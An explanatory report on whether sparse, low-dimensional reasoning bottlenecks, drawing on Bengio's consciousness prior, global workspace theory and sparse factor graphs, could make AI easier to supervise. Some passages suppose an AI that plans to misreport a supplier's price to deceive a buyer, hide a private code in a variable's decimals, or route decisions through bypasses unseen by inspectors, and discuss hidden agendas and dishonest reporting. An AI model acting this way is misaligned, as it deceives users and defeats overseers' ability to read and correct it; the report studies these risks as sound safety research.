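# Sparse, low-dimensional bottlenecks in AI reasoning, and whether they help alignment

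## What a bottleneck in reasoning is

A bottleneck is a point in a system that information must pass through and that can carry much less than what feeds into it. Deliberate human thought seems to have one. A person multiplying 32 by 47 mentally works on a digit or two at a time and has to set the rest aside, even though the same brain is also maintaining balance and recognising faces without effort. Most artificial neural networks have no such constraint, and any of the thousands of numbers that feed into each step may affect the result. Since the late 2010s, some AI researchers, notably Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, have proposed building the constraint in, so that a system reasons through a channel that holds a few items with few dependencies between them. Other researchers look for such channels in systems that were not designed to have them.

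### Inductive bias and other terms

The proposal is fundamentally about inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learning system prefer some solutions over others that fit its training data equally well. A child who hears the word "dog" as a brown spaniel walks past could take it to mean spaniels, brown things, or anything on a lead. Most children guess that it means the kind of animal. The single example fits all of these meanings, so the preference must come from the learner.

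Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, start from the "no free lunch" theorem, under which any learning method that does better on some kinds of data does worse on others. Designers therefore have to choose which assumptions to make about the data. For example, a convolutional network applies the same pattern detector at every position in an image, which builds in the assumption that a cat looks the same in the left corner as in the right.

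Goyal and Bengio point out that such an assumption works like extra training data, and that more data can make up for the lack of one. A good assumption may therefore help little where data are plentiful. Its value should show mainly in out-of-distribution generalisation, that is, performance on inputs that differ systematically from the training data. They give the example of an equation in which a country's output grows 5 per cent every year. It may fit past figures well but fail when circumstances change, whereas E = mc² still holds.

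A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. An image or a sentence enters as a list of numbers, and each stage, or layer, multiplies and adds these to produce another list. Such a list is called an activation vector, and its dimension is the count of numbers in it. The multipliers are the network's parameters, which training adjusts little by little until the outputs match the examples. A module is a part of a network with its own parameters, and often its own inputs, that exchanges information with other parts. Attention is an operation that scores several vectors for relevance and passes on their average, weighted by score, so vectors with low scores contribute almost nothing.

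Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one vector for each token position. Each layer reads from that vector and adds its result to it. The running total is called the residual stream.

Researchers find out what a vector inside a network does by interfering with it. In an ablation, they remove a component or direction and see what stops working. In a transplant, they replace a vector from a run on one input with the corresponding vector from a run on another. If a network given a text about Paris answers as though the text were about Rome after the transplant, the vector carried information about which city it was.

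### Four senses of "small"

"Small", "sparse" and "low-dimensional" describe different properties of a bottleneck, though researchers often use them interchangeably. A channel can have few dimensions, meaning that its vector has few entries. It can have few elements active at once, meaning that the vector may be long but most of its entries are zero at any moment. It can carry few bits, where *n* bits can distinguish 2ⁿ states. Or it can have few links between its variables, so that each variable depends directly on only a few others.

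Four channels make the difference plain. The figures assume that the computer stores each number in 16 bits, a common format.

| Channel | Entries | Non-zero at once | Most bits it can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense vector of 1,000 numbers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 16,000 |
| Vector of 10 numbers | 10 | 10 | 160 |
| Vector of 1,000 numbers, 10 of them non-zero | 1,000 | 10 | about 238 |
| Ten symbols, each from a list of 1,000 | 10 | 10 | about 100 |

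In the third row, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose which ten of the thousand entries are active, so that choice alone provides about 78 bits. The values of those entries add 160 bits. The sparse vector can therefore carry more than the short one with the same number of active elements. In the last row, each symbol carries about 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If each possible symbol had its own on/off entry, the same ten symbols would fill a vector of 10,000 entries and still carry 100 bits.

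The number of dimensions alone does not limit how much information a vector can carry. For example, a whole novel can be encoded as a single number between 0 and 1 by giving each letter a two-digit code and writing the codes in order after a decimal point. No ordinary network could recover the text from that number, because computers round and training is imprecise, but that limit comes from the rounding rather than the number of dimensions. A vector can also have many active dimensions and carry little information. If its 1,000 entries are always either all 1 or all −1, every dimension is active, but the vector carries only one bit.

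A system with few active elements can still use many dimensions. If each input activates only a few of a thousand entries, different inputs can together use all thousand. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) make this point in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* about the J-space, a small set of internal representations in a language model that are ready to be put into words. They describe the J-space as a sparse set of directions, not a linear subspace.

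Links are a separate matter, because they belong to the rules that act on a representation. A rule that relates all ten symbols, written out as a table, needs a row for every combination, or 10³⁰ rows. If each symbol depends only on its neighbour, nine tables of a million rows are enough. The channel has the same ten slots and 100-bit ceiling in both cases, but a system could learn the second set of rules from far fewer examples.

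A claim that some bottleneck is small therefore needs a unit.

### Global workspace theory

Many of these designs are modeled on global workspace theory, a theory of the human mind that the psychologist Bernard Baars set out in 1988. Baars took the architecture, in which specialist routines cooperate through a common memory, from AI. According to his *In the Theatre of Consciousness* (1997), groups around Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had developed it. The passages in the University at Buffalo's *Baars (1988) quotes* (2009) compare the workspace to a classroom blackboard and to a television station.

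Baars wanted to explain why the brain runs a vast number of specialised processes in parallel while its conscious part is slow and narrow. Someone who hears two stories at once, one in each ear, can follow only one, and a pocket calculator can store more numbers than a person can keep in mind. He proposed that the conscious part gives access to all those processes.

*A Case for AI Consciousness* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2024) divides the process described by global workspace theory into three operations. The first is uptake, in which many modules produce information that could enter the workspace, but there is room for only a little of it, so attention selects what enters. The workspace then combines and transforms this information step by step. Finally, it broadcasts the content to all the modules, which use it as they resume working in parallel. In a pairwise design, modules would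 instead exchange information directly. Linking twenty modules this way would take 190 two-way connections, compared with twenty if each connects to a shared workspace.

In *Qu’est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux ?*, Dehaene (2026) illustrates broadcast with the low-fuel lamp in a car. A driver who notices the lamp can change route, look for a filling station or mention it to a passenger. In the car itself, one program may hold the reading while the others don't use it.

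*A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks* (Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux, 1998) simulates how the parts could fit together, using a small network for the Stroop test, in which people see a colour word in ink of another colour. Naming the ink takes more effort than reading the word, because the habit of reading gets in the way. In the network, direct connections ran from words to spoken names, and weaker ones ran from ink colours to names. These were enough for the easy tasks without the workspace units. When the task changed to naming the ink, the network first made a run of errors. The errors raised a "vigilance" signal, workspace units switched on in varying patterns for about 30 trials, and the network settled on a pattern that amplified the colour signal and suppressed the word. The workspace was built in by hand, so the simulation shows that the mechanism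 can work, but not whether brains use it.

On this theory, most processing happens outside the workspace. Vision takes an enormous amount of computation but feels effortless, while working out 37 − 9 takes conscious effort. A bypass is a route by which information reaches the output without passing through the bottleneck, and on this theory the brain has many of them. Anyone who hopes to follow a machine's thinking by watching its workspace has to consider that the machine may have bypasses too.

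A second limit on what a workspace could reveal is that it holds goals and intermediate results but does not hold the processes that produce them. Dehaene and Naccache (2001), in *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness*, observe that people who multiply 32 by 47 can report the steps they took but have no idea how they got each individual product.

The theory is disputed as an account of consciousness. *Rethinking Consciousness* (Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, 2025) reports that a consortium tested it against its main rival, integrated information theory, and that the results challenged core assumptions of both. In the journal *Neuron* in October 2026, the neuroscientists Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen asked whether the grand theories of consciousness had proved useful. *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?* (Highfield, 2026) sums up their answer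 as no.

Philosophers distinguish access consciousness, which is the availability of information for reasoning, speech and action, from phenomenal consciousness, which is felt experience. Bottleneck designs concern the first, that is, how a system selects, holds and shares information. Whether machines feel anything is a separate, contested question. Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*, disagrees with a recent *Nature* article by Seth, Block and Tononi, who argue that silicon-based AI is unlikely ever to be conscious. Whoever is right, a workspace could make a system more reliable or easier to read.

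### How much people can hold in mind

Designers who want to copy the human limit need to know what it is, and psychologists have argued about that for seventy years. In 1956 George Miller distinguished two limits that both seemed to lie near seven. One applies to judging a quantity and is measured in bits. Listeners transmitted about 2.3 bits when they judged the loudness of a tone, enough for about five categories, and about 2.5 bits when they judged its pitch. When they judged both together, they transmitted 3.1 bits, well short of the sum.

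Miller concluded that immediate memory is instead limited by the number of items, or "chunks", almost regardless of what each contains. People could repeat about nine binary digits, worth one bit each, and about five words drawn at random from a list of 1,000, worth 10 bits each, so they remembered about 9 bits in one case and 50 in the other. Learning can put more information into each chunk. For example, eighteen binary digits are too many to remember, but grouping them in threes and renaming each group turns them into six digits between 0 and 7. In an experiment by Sidney Smith, people who studied such a code for five or ten minutes could repeat more binary digits in every case, though the gain was smaller than expected. A machine with few slots can likewise learn to put more information into each slot over a long training run.

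Seven now looks high to many researchers. In *The Magical Mystery Four* (2010), Nelson Cowan estimated that the central store of young adults holds three to five meaningful items. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* recounts that Chen and Cowan found a limit of about three chunks when they kept people from silently rehearsing. Others still report six or seven. In *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024) compared a task used by each group and found that the estimates differed by one unit once both tasks used suitable conditions. They suggest that both tasks draw on the same capacity, and that people use one unit to keep the procedure in mind in the task with the lower score. Other models have no fixed number of slots, and attention spreads over all the items, making each less precise.

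It may even be wrong to measure working memory by counting items. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) gave people lists of words and tested them on one word at a time. People made more errors on longer lists, but they mostly confused the word with others on the same list and very rarely chose one from outside it. They still remembered the words but had lost track of which belonged where. This suggests that working memory is limited in its capacity for temporary links, here between words and their places in the list.

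According to Dehaene, the workspace holds only one mental object at a time, fewer than any of these figures. Baars reconciles this limit with the larger figures for working memory by comparing working memory to a theatre stage and conscious content to the one bright spot on it. A designer who wants to imitate human thought can therefore justify anywhere from one to seven slots.

### Three hopes

Alignment means making AI systems act as the people responsible for them intend, including in untested situations. Bottlenecks might help with this in three ways, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

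The first hope is better generalisation. Goyal and Bengio expect that biases modelled on conscious thought would let a system cope with new situations after few examples. Two of these biases matter most here, and Bengio's "consciousness prior" combines them. One is a preference for high-level variables that people can name in words, such as whether a ball is falling, over pixels or single activations. The other is a preference for sparse dependencies, where each learned rule involves only a few variables. Testing whether a bottleneck improves generalisation requires comparing systems that differ only in the bottleneck, on inputs unlike those in training. The success of a workspace design is not enough evidence, because a workspace also shares information widely, and that sharing may explain the improvement.

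The second is that people could read the reasoning more easily, since there would be less to inspect. This depends on there being no important bypass and on the channel carrying only what its variables are supposed to mean. Any other information it carries is leakage. An extreme example is the novel packed into one decimal, which an inspector could mistake for a score between 0 and 1.

The third hope is that such systems would reason in concepts people share. Making a channel small and open to inspection doesn't guarantee this. For example, two networks trained to cooperate through ten symbols could develop a code in which every symbol reliably affects the outcome but none matches anything people have a word for.

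## The argument that bottlenecks would make AI safer

The hopes for better generalisation, readable reasoning and shared concepts can be joined into one argument for safety. Bengio and his co-authors supply most of its steps, but in different works and for different purposes. Reconstructed as a chain, it runs:

1. Deliberate human reasoning handles a few items at a time.
2. At the level of those items, each fact about the world involves few variables.
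3. A network forced into the same form will generalise better.
4. A person can read a few items.
5. The items will be concepts that people share.
6. People can check and correct reasoning that they can read in their own concepts.

Premises 1 to 3 are about how well a system works, and premises 4 to 6 are about whether people can supervise it.

### From human thought to better generalisation

In *The Consciousness Prior*, Bengio (2017) proposed a design based on premise 1. A very large vector holds everything a learning agent currently represents. An attention mechanism picks a handful of its elements to form a much smaller vector, which represents the agent's current thought. The choice depends on the large vector, the previous thought and random noise, and the noise lets the agent try different interpretations. Bengio reported no experiments. Goyal and Bengio later suggested that such a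 thought carries about as much information as a single sentence.

One objection is that most processing happens outside the workspace, so these few items may contribute very little. Bengio (2021), in the lecture *From Conscious Processing to System 2 Deep Learning*, said that most human knowledge is implicit and cannot be put into words. Goyal and Bengio reply that the small part matters when habits fail. For example, a driver on a familiar road can chat with a passenger, but may ask for quiet on reaching a road block. This reply is enough for an argument about generalisation, but it is less reassuring for supervision because most processing would still happen outside the workspace.

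To support premise 2, Goyal and Bengio give the example "If I drop the ball, it will fall on the ground". This sentence mentions very few variables and still makes a strong prediction, whereas nobody can reliably predict one pixel of an image from three others. But it leaves out many conditions. The ball won't fall if it is full of helium, if it is hanging from a string, or if someone catches it. Perhaps facts only seem to involve few variables because people mention so few.

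Goyal and Bengio can answer that a rule may hold with some probability rather than always, and that they claim sparsity only for knowledge people can put into words. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to expect simple rules. Quantum physics covers large molecules in principle, but the calculations become unmanageable, so chemists use rougher rules that hold in a narrower range. Biologists do the same for still larger systems. Any reasoner with limited computing power would find such shortcuts useful, but the exceptions they omit may be the cases that matter most for safety.

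Premise 3 is Goyal and Bengio's main claim. They argue that when the world changes, usually only one or a few mechanisms change. Suppose a model describes towns by altitude and average temperature. It could store how common each altitude is and how temperature depends on altitude, or it could store how common each temperature is and how altitude depends on temperature. Both versions can fit the same data. If the next towns are all in the mountains, a model that treats altitude as the cause only has to update how common each altitude is. A model that treats temperature as the cause has to relearn both parts. Goyal and Bengio cite two-variable simulations in which the model with the correct causal direction adapted faster. The advantage was clearest after about 10 to 30 new examples and disappeared with enough data.

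That advantage comes from dividing knowledge in the right places, which a narrow channel doesn't guarantee. A network could pass on three variables at a time and still relate them by rules that mix all its knowledge together. Goyal and Bengio accept that there may be a huge number of ways to divide knowledge into modules. They therefore combine several biases: the variables should act as causes and effects, changes should be local, and the same rule should apply to many objects. Premise 3 is more plausible for a narrow channel combined with these biases than for the channel alone, and only experiments can show how much the channel contributes.

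### From few items to shared concepts

*The Consciousness Prior* states Premise 4 almost in passing. People often complain that deep networks cannot explain themselves, and Bengio suggested that his approach would help, because an agent could more easily put its high-level state into words.

Even a few items per step can add up to a lot of reading. If a system takes 10,000 steps with three items in each, a reader who spends ten seconds on each step needs about 28 hours to read all 30,000 items, and also has to understand the rules that lead from each step to the next. Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 that the system should give a summary, and that a person or another AI could then ask it to justify any part in more detail, as scientists do in peer review. This would make the task manageable if the summary matches the actual steps and the questioner knows which parts to question.

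Goyal and Bengio state premise 5 directly, arguing that because people can report their conscious thoughts in language, the variables they reason with must be close to words and phrases. This does not show that a network's variables would also be close to words and phrases. People's thoughts may fit their words partly because people learn concepts by talking to one another, which a network that learns alone does not do.

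The best reply is to train the network with language. Bengio proposed in 2017 that training should favour thoughts that map onto a sentence another agent, such as a human teacher, might say. Goyal and Bengio would pair language with the things it refers to, without requiring a human label for each variable. They also point out that people coin new words when the existing ones can't explain a change briefly, so people might learn some of a network's unfamiliar concepts. In these proposals, much of the benefit that premise 5 seems to credit to the bottleneck comes from contact with language. Bengio recommended leaving language out of the first experiments to see whether the training objective could find high-level concepts by itself.

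### The Scientist AI proposal

Bengio and colleagues linked bottlenecks to AI safety in 2025, when they proposed the Scientist AI, a system meant to explain the world without pursuing goals in it. Neither *The Consciousness Prior* nor Goyal and Bengio's paper argues that a bottleneck would make AI safe. The Scientist AI has a world model that generates theories about what caused the observed data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to estimate the probability of any answer to a question. They make it "a core safety requirement" that people understand why the system produces its statements. The system's theories would be sparse causal models, in which each mechanism involves as few variables as possible.

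Bengio and colleagues also expect this preference for simple theories to make hidden agendas less likely. Each extra bit in a theory's description halves its prior probability, so ten bits of hidden instructions would make the theory 1,024 times less likely before any data are considered. Evidence could more than offset this. If the theory made each of 1,000 independent observations 1.01 times as probable as the simpler theory did, its relative odds would rise by a factor of about 21,000. Bengio and colleagues reply that an elaborate agenda would need many more than ten bits and would probably make the theory's predictions worse, but they say the threat needs more research.

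The inference machine, which gives the answers, is a neural network and much harder to read. Bengio and colleagues accept that its intuitive answers, which will often be the more precise ones, will generally remain uninterpretable. They compare it to a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water but relies on quick intuitions about water in daily life. In this report's terms, the design has a bypass, so a reader could understand the theory perfectly and still not know how the system reached a particular answer.

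Developers usually correct a system by training it on feedback about its faults, which raises a further problem for premise 6. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies how to train an AI to report honestly what it believes about things people cannot observe. It proves that training on feedback that depends only on the AI's behaviour cannot guarantee an honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect during training. The agent may learn to give answers that people would judge true, which is a different goal from honesty whenever people can be wrong.

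The theorem doesn't rule out training that probably works, and it covers only training that depends on behaviour. A checker who can see the variables behind an answer has evidence beyond behaviour. This is the best defence of premise 6, but it assumes that the visible variables produced the answer.

By 2026 Bengio's group had come to rely on a different argument. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, base their case mainly on how the system learns. The training data separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true", and training never rewards the predictor for what its answers bring about in the world. Under stated assumptions, they prove that the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most

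*C* × *R*.

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any one level of training error, before training has favoured some over others, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. For illustration, if *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that both quantities are small but do not measure them. The bound does not require anyone to read the system's reasoning.

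Readable reasoning still has a supporting role. When the system deliberates, a component called the Explainer proposes statements relevant to the question. The predictor estimates how likely each is to be true and uses these estimates to help produce the answer. An explanation that sounds plausible but doesn't support its conclusion should therefore increase the training error. Bengio and colleagues say this only partly solves the problem, because the network could hold beliefs that never appear as statements. The predictor can also answer directly, without the Explainer. LawZero, the nonprofit behind the work, where Bengio is scientific director, more confidently calls the system's predictions "transparent, auditable and verifiable".

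The six-step argument is therefore a reconstruction. Premises 1, 2, 3 and 5 come from Goyal and Bengio, who used them to argue that bottlenecks help generalisation. Premise 4 began as a remark in 2017 and became part of the Scientist AI safety proposal in 2025. The idea of checking in premise 6 also comes from that proposal, but the proposal describes people questioning explanations rather than correcting the reasoning itself.

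### Three imagined networks

Suppose a company uses an AI to choose between suppliers, and the AI is supposed to reason through three variables at a time. In one version, the variables show that supplier A is more expensive, that the buyer won't check, and that the AI intends to report A as the cheapest. Staff can read this plan, and the AI is following it, but they can only stop the deception if someone is looking and can act in time.

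A different version shows accurate figures for price, delivery time and quality, and its recommendations look reasonable, but they come from a bypass that favours suppliers whose paperwork resembles training examples. Staff could detect this by changing the variables. For example, they could swap the two prices inside the channel in a case where price should decide the recommendation. If the recommendation stays the same, the price variable isn't driving it.

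Now suppose there is no bypass, but the variables carry a hidden code. One variable looks like a price and is correct to the nearest dollar, but its decimals encode which supplier the rest of the network should favour. Changing the variable changes the recommendation, so the same test would confirm that it matters, but staff would still misunderstand why. This is a form of leakage, and whether it is dangerous depends on what the code is for.

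These cases show the difference between three properties. Variables are readable if people can correctly tell what they represent. They are used if the output depends on them rather than on a path that bypasses them. The reasoning is harmless if acting on it does no harm.

| What the variables do | Readable | Used | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show an intention to deceive | Yes | Yes | No |
| Give accurate figures that a bypass ignores | Yes | No | Unknown |
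| Carry a private code | No | Yes | Unknown |

The six premises leave out the claim that the model uses the variables. Premises 4 and 5 concern whether people can read them, and premise 6 concerns checking and correcting. The Explainer in the 2026 design is an attempt to fill this gap, since its statements have to contribute to the prediction. Even with the gap filled, people would have to recognise harmful reasoning and be able to act on it.

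### The bitter lesson

An objection to the whole programme comes from the computer scientist Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Drawing on seventy years of AI research, he argued that general methods which exploit growing computing power, chiefly search and learning, eventually beat systems with human knowledge built in, as in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Built-in knowledge tended to help at first and then hold progress back. Sutton also considered the contents of minds hopelessly complex and warned against building in simple ideas about them. A channel modelled on conscious thought seems to be one such idea.

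Goyal and Bengio cite Sutton and grant that scaling up networks may also help to close the gap with human thought. The Scientist AI proposal tries to combine the two approaches. Bengio and colleagues point out that the rules of Go fit on a page, but playing well takes a large network, which can train on as many games as its computers can generate from those rules. Similarly, the Scientist AI's theories would stay compact while its inference machine could grow. This comparison relies on premise 2, because it assumes that the rest of the world has rules as compact as those of Go.

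Someone who accepts Sutton's history may still think safety is worth some loss of performance. A hospital, for instance, might choose a slightly less accurate system if its doctors could see what a diagnosis depended on. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says no such sacrifice is needed, because the honesty that makes the predictor useful also makes deception unlikely. But this claim about accuracy and safety within one design does not settle whether the design could match an unrestricted system with the same computing power, and the paper treats competitive performance as a separate question. Developers would also have to pay to train the predictor from scratch, because it would not start from an existing language model.

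The size of the loss matters because, as Bengio and colleagues observed in 2025, companies and countries are competing to build the most capable systems. A developer who accepts a weaker system for safety may lose out to one who does not. The Scientist AI that Bengio and colleagues propose could avoid this problem by serving as a guardrail. It would estimate the probability that another AI's proposed action will cause harm, and block the action if that probability is too high. It would not have to match the other AI at everything, but it would have to foresee the harm in plans it might not have been able to devise itself.

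## Sparse factor graphs over high-level variables

The safety argument relies on the technical claim that, with the right choice of variables, knowledge about the world breaks up into small pieces that each involve only a few variables. Bengio's "The Consciousness Prior" describes a learning system based on that claim. The 2017 version described the system's parts, and a 2019 revision added the mathematical form, a sparse factor graph.

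### The consciousness prior step by step

At each moment *t*, an encoder network reads the current observation *x*ₜ, such as a camera image, and combines it with its own previous output:

*h*ₜ = *F*(*x*ₜ, *h*ₜ₋₁)

Attention then selects the current thought, *c*ₜ, from the large representation *h*ₜ:

*c*ₜ = *C*(*h*ₜ, *c*ₜ₋₁, *m*ₜ₋₁, *z*ₜ)

Bengio calls *c*ₜ the conscious state, and *z*ₜ is the random noise. The 2019 revision added the memory *m*, which the system may update with each new state:

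*m*ₜ = *M*(*m*ₜ₋₁, *c*ₜ)

The training signal comes from another network, the verifier, which compares the present with a thought from *k* steps earlier:

*V*(*h*ₜ, *c*ₜ₋ₖ) ∈ ℝ

Its output is a single number, for example the probability that the earlier thought was true, given what the system represents now.

Suppose a robot watches a child pile up blocks. *h*ₜ might include the edges, colour and position of every block, while *c*ₜ holds only that the pile is leaning and will fall off the table. A few seconds later, the verifier checks this prediction against the new *h*ₜ. Bengio uses a pile of blocks as an example because it is easy to predict whether the blocks will land on or off the table, but hard, even for people, to predict where each one will land. Predicting every pixel would be harder still. Training also passes the prediction error back to the encoder, which should learn variables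 that allow short, reliable predictions.

The verifier has to identify which element a prediction was about, so Bengio suggests giving each element a key, which works like a name, alongside its value. Suppose the robot predicts that the red block will land on the floor, but the block stays on the table. A system that matches predictions to outcomes by overall similarity may never pair this prediction with its outcome, and would miss the error most useful for learning.

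If the attention mechanism were rewarded only for true predictions, it could score perfectly by always predicting that the table will stay brown. Bengio left open which objective would make it pick useful elements. He suggested using the agent's task reward, perhaps with some pressure to vary its thoughts. But that reward favours whatever helps with the task, which may not include what a human supervisor wants to know.

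Bengio advised starting with toy problems where researchers already know the right concepts and can quickly check whether a system has found them. He reported no experiments, but shared-workspace networks later implemented the attention step.

### Factor graphs

A factor graph describes how probable each combination of values is for a set of variables *S* = {*V*₁, …, *V*ₙ}. It does this with a product:

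*P*(*S*) = ∏ⱼ *f*ⱼ(*S*ⱼ) / *Z*

Each factor *f*ⱼ assigns a number to every combination of values of the variables in a subset *S*ⱼ, and the number is higher when the values fit together well. ∏ⱼ means that the numbers from all the factors are multiplied. *Z* is the sum of these products over every possible combination of values of all the variables, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

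The consciousness prior assumes that every subset *S*ⱼ is small. Bengio adds that most factors should be strong, so that knowing some of a factor's variables allows a confident prediction of the others. He bases both assumptions on language, since a sentence mentions few things and is worth saying only if it is informative.

Small factors take less storage than a full probability table. Twenty yes/no variables have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, and a full table stores the probability of all but one, because the last follows from the rest. A factor over three yes/no variables has only eight entries, so twenty of these factors need 160. With forty variables, the full table grows to about 1.1 trillion numbers, while forty three-variable factors need 320.

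They also make each step of reasoning cheaper. Suppose one of the twenty factors links whether a ball has been released, whether something supports it, and whether it falls. Another links whether it falls, whether the floor is hard, and whether there is a thud. The system knows that the ball was released without support above a hard floor, and that there was a thud. In this situation, say the first factor gives 99 to falling and 1 to not falling, and the second gives 9 and 1. No other factor mentions falling, so the other eighteen have the same value either way and cancel out, as does *Z*:

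*P*(falls | everything else) / *P*(does not fall | everything else) = (99 × 9) / (1 × 1) = 891

The system reached odds of 891 to 1 by consulting two factors and four other variables. With twenty factors of three variables each, each of the twenty variables appears in three factors on average and so has at most about six direct neighbours. A small conscious state is enough for a step like this. Bengio expects attention to move through the parts of the graph relevant to the system's current goal, and does not expect the system to write out the whole graph. The system could create new factors as it needed them.

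The calculation is this short only because the system has the neighbours' values. If it had no value for whether the ball had been released, it would have to infer this from other variables, which might also be uncertain. An exact answer can then require summing over a huge number of combinations of values. A series of short thoughts avoids this work, but it can reach a wrong answer if attention never selects a factor that matters.

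Whether a graph is sparse also depends on the choice of variables. For example, a lamp might have twenty switches, each of which turns it on if it is off and off if it is on. Knowing the positions of nineteen switches tells you nothing about whether the lamp is on, and no set of three-variable factors over the switches and the lamp can express the rule. But if the system adds eighteen variables for intermediate results, nineteen rules with three variables each are enough. The first new variable records whether the lamp would be on if only switches 1 and 2 existed, the next adds switch 3, and so on. A person could check these rules much more easily than a million-row table of every switch setting, but the system would first have to find the intermediate variables.

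### Changes that affect few factors

The earlier example of altitude and temperature also relied on the assumption that when the world changes, few factors change. Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019) treat this as separate from the assumption of sparse links and test it in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*. In their example, rain causes people to open umbrellas, and a wetter climate does not change how people respond to rain.

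Suppose a model records rainfall and the number of open umbrellas, each in ten bands. As with the towns, it can treat either variable as the cause. Each list of ten probabilities has nine free numbers, because the ten probabilities add up to 1.

| Numbers in the model | Rain → umbrellas (right) | Umbrellas → rain (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the first variable | 9 | 9 |
| Probabilities of the second, for each value of the first | 90 | 90 |
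| Total | 99 | 99 |
| To relearn when the climate changes | 9 | 99 |

The wrong model has to relearn everything because both of its parts depend on how common rain is. For example, when a few umbrellas are open, rain is more likely in a wet city than in a desert. With a hundred bands for each variable, the wrong model has to relearn 9,999 numbers, while the right model has to relearn 99.

Bengio and colleagues trained both kinds of model on simulated data with ten values per variable, then changed the distribution of the cause. Over 10,000 runs, the model with the right direction typically had the early advantage described above. They then used this difference to learn the direction itself. The system holds a belief σ(*γ*), a number between 0 and 1, that *A* causes *B*. After each change it adjusts *γ* to reduce its total prediction error *R* on the new data *D*₂, using the gradient

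∂*R*/∂*γ* = σ(*γ*) − *P*(*A* → *B* | *D*₂)

Suppose the system starts with a belief of 0.5 that *A* causes *B*, and the new data raise the probability to 0.88. The gradient is −0.38, so training increases *γ*, which raises the belief. In the experiments, the belief rose from 0.5 to nearly 1 within 500 such changes.

Counting the parameters to relearn does not prove that the right model learns faster. In *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020) point out that known bounds on the speed of this kind of training depend on how far the parameters have to move, and typically not on how many there are. They proved that when the cause changes, the square of this distance is at least *K* times larger for the wrong model, where *K* is the number of values per variable, which supports the original claim.

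The right model does not reliably adapt faster when the effect changes, for example when a charity hands out open umbrellas at random, whatever the weather. With ten bands, the right model has to relearn 90 numbers and the wrong one 99, which suggests a small advantage. But when Le Priol and colleagues simulated this kind of change with twenty values per variable, the wrong model adapted faster under one way of generating the data, and neither had a consistent advantage under the other. They describe this as "falsifying the initial hypothesis". In the first setting, the right model still adapted faster on average over an equal mix of changes to causes and effects. The benefit for generalisation therefore depends on which changes a system meets.

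Most of these experiments gave the learner the correct variables. In one exception, Bengio and colleagues mixed the two variables by rotating them, as if turning the axes of a chart, and the system learned to undo the rotation. It only had to learn one angle, and they call this the simplest possible encoder. By contrast, a network that reads camera images has to work out its variables from thousands of pixels.

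### Finding the variables

Researchers call a representation disentangled if each of its variables tracks one underlying factor, such as an object's size or position. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that no method can guarantee a disentangled representation from unlabelled data unless it makes assumptions about both the model and the data.

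Images of a single dot show why. Let its horizontal position *a* and its vertical position *b* vary independently, following the same bell curve. Now describe the dot by its position along the two diagonals:

*u* = (*a* + *b*)/√2 and *v* = (*a* − *b*)/√2

These new variables are also independent, follow the same bell curve, and describe every image equally well, but moving the dot sideways changes both of them. The images alone give no basis for choosing between the two descriptions. The theorem extends this to any two or more independent factors with a continuous distribution. Infinitely many alternative descriptions produce the same data, with every new variable depending on every old one.

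Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that real data might still have structure that the right inductive bias could exploit. To test existing biases, they trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image datasets. The random starting point and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They also found no way to pick out good models without labels, and no evidence that more disentangled models needed fewer examples to learn later tasks.

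Most of these methods encouraged variables to be independent, which is not what Bengio meant by "disentangled". He points out that "fork" and "knife" are separate concepts but often occur together. The consciousness prior is instead the assumption that the variables have few links between them, and this assumption can make recovery possible.

Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization*, consider a scene with a tree, a robot and a ball. A remote control steers the robot, the robot can kick the ball, and both can bump into the tree. The learner sees only the images and the commands. Suppose it replaces the tree's position with the sum of the tree's and the robot's positions. It loses no information, because subtracting the robot's position recovers the tree's. But the links become denser:

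| Next value of | Depends on, with separate variables | Depends on, with the sum in place of the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Tree (or sum) | tree | sum, robot, command |
| Robot | robot, tree, command | robot, sum, command |
| Ball | ball, robot, tree | ball, robot, sum |
| Total links | 7 | 9 |

A learner that prefers the fewest links will therefore choose the separate variables. Lachapelle and colleagues prove that this works in general if the world's rules are varied enough and the pattern of links singles out each variable. The second condition holds, for example, when each variable depends on its own past and no two variables affect each other.

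Two billiard balls that can hit each other break that rule. Each affects the other, so the learner cannot tell them apart from the pattern of links alone. If it can also push each ball separately, it can distinguish them. This is the same idea as learning from sparse changes, since each push alters only one thing.

The theorem recovers the variables only up to their order and scale. The learner might find the ball's position but store it as variable 3 in unfamiliar units, so anyone hoping to read the system's reasoning would still have to work out what variable 3 means.

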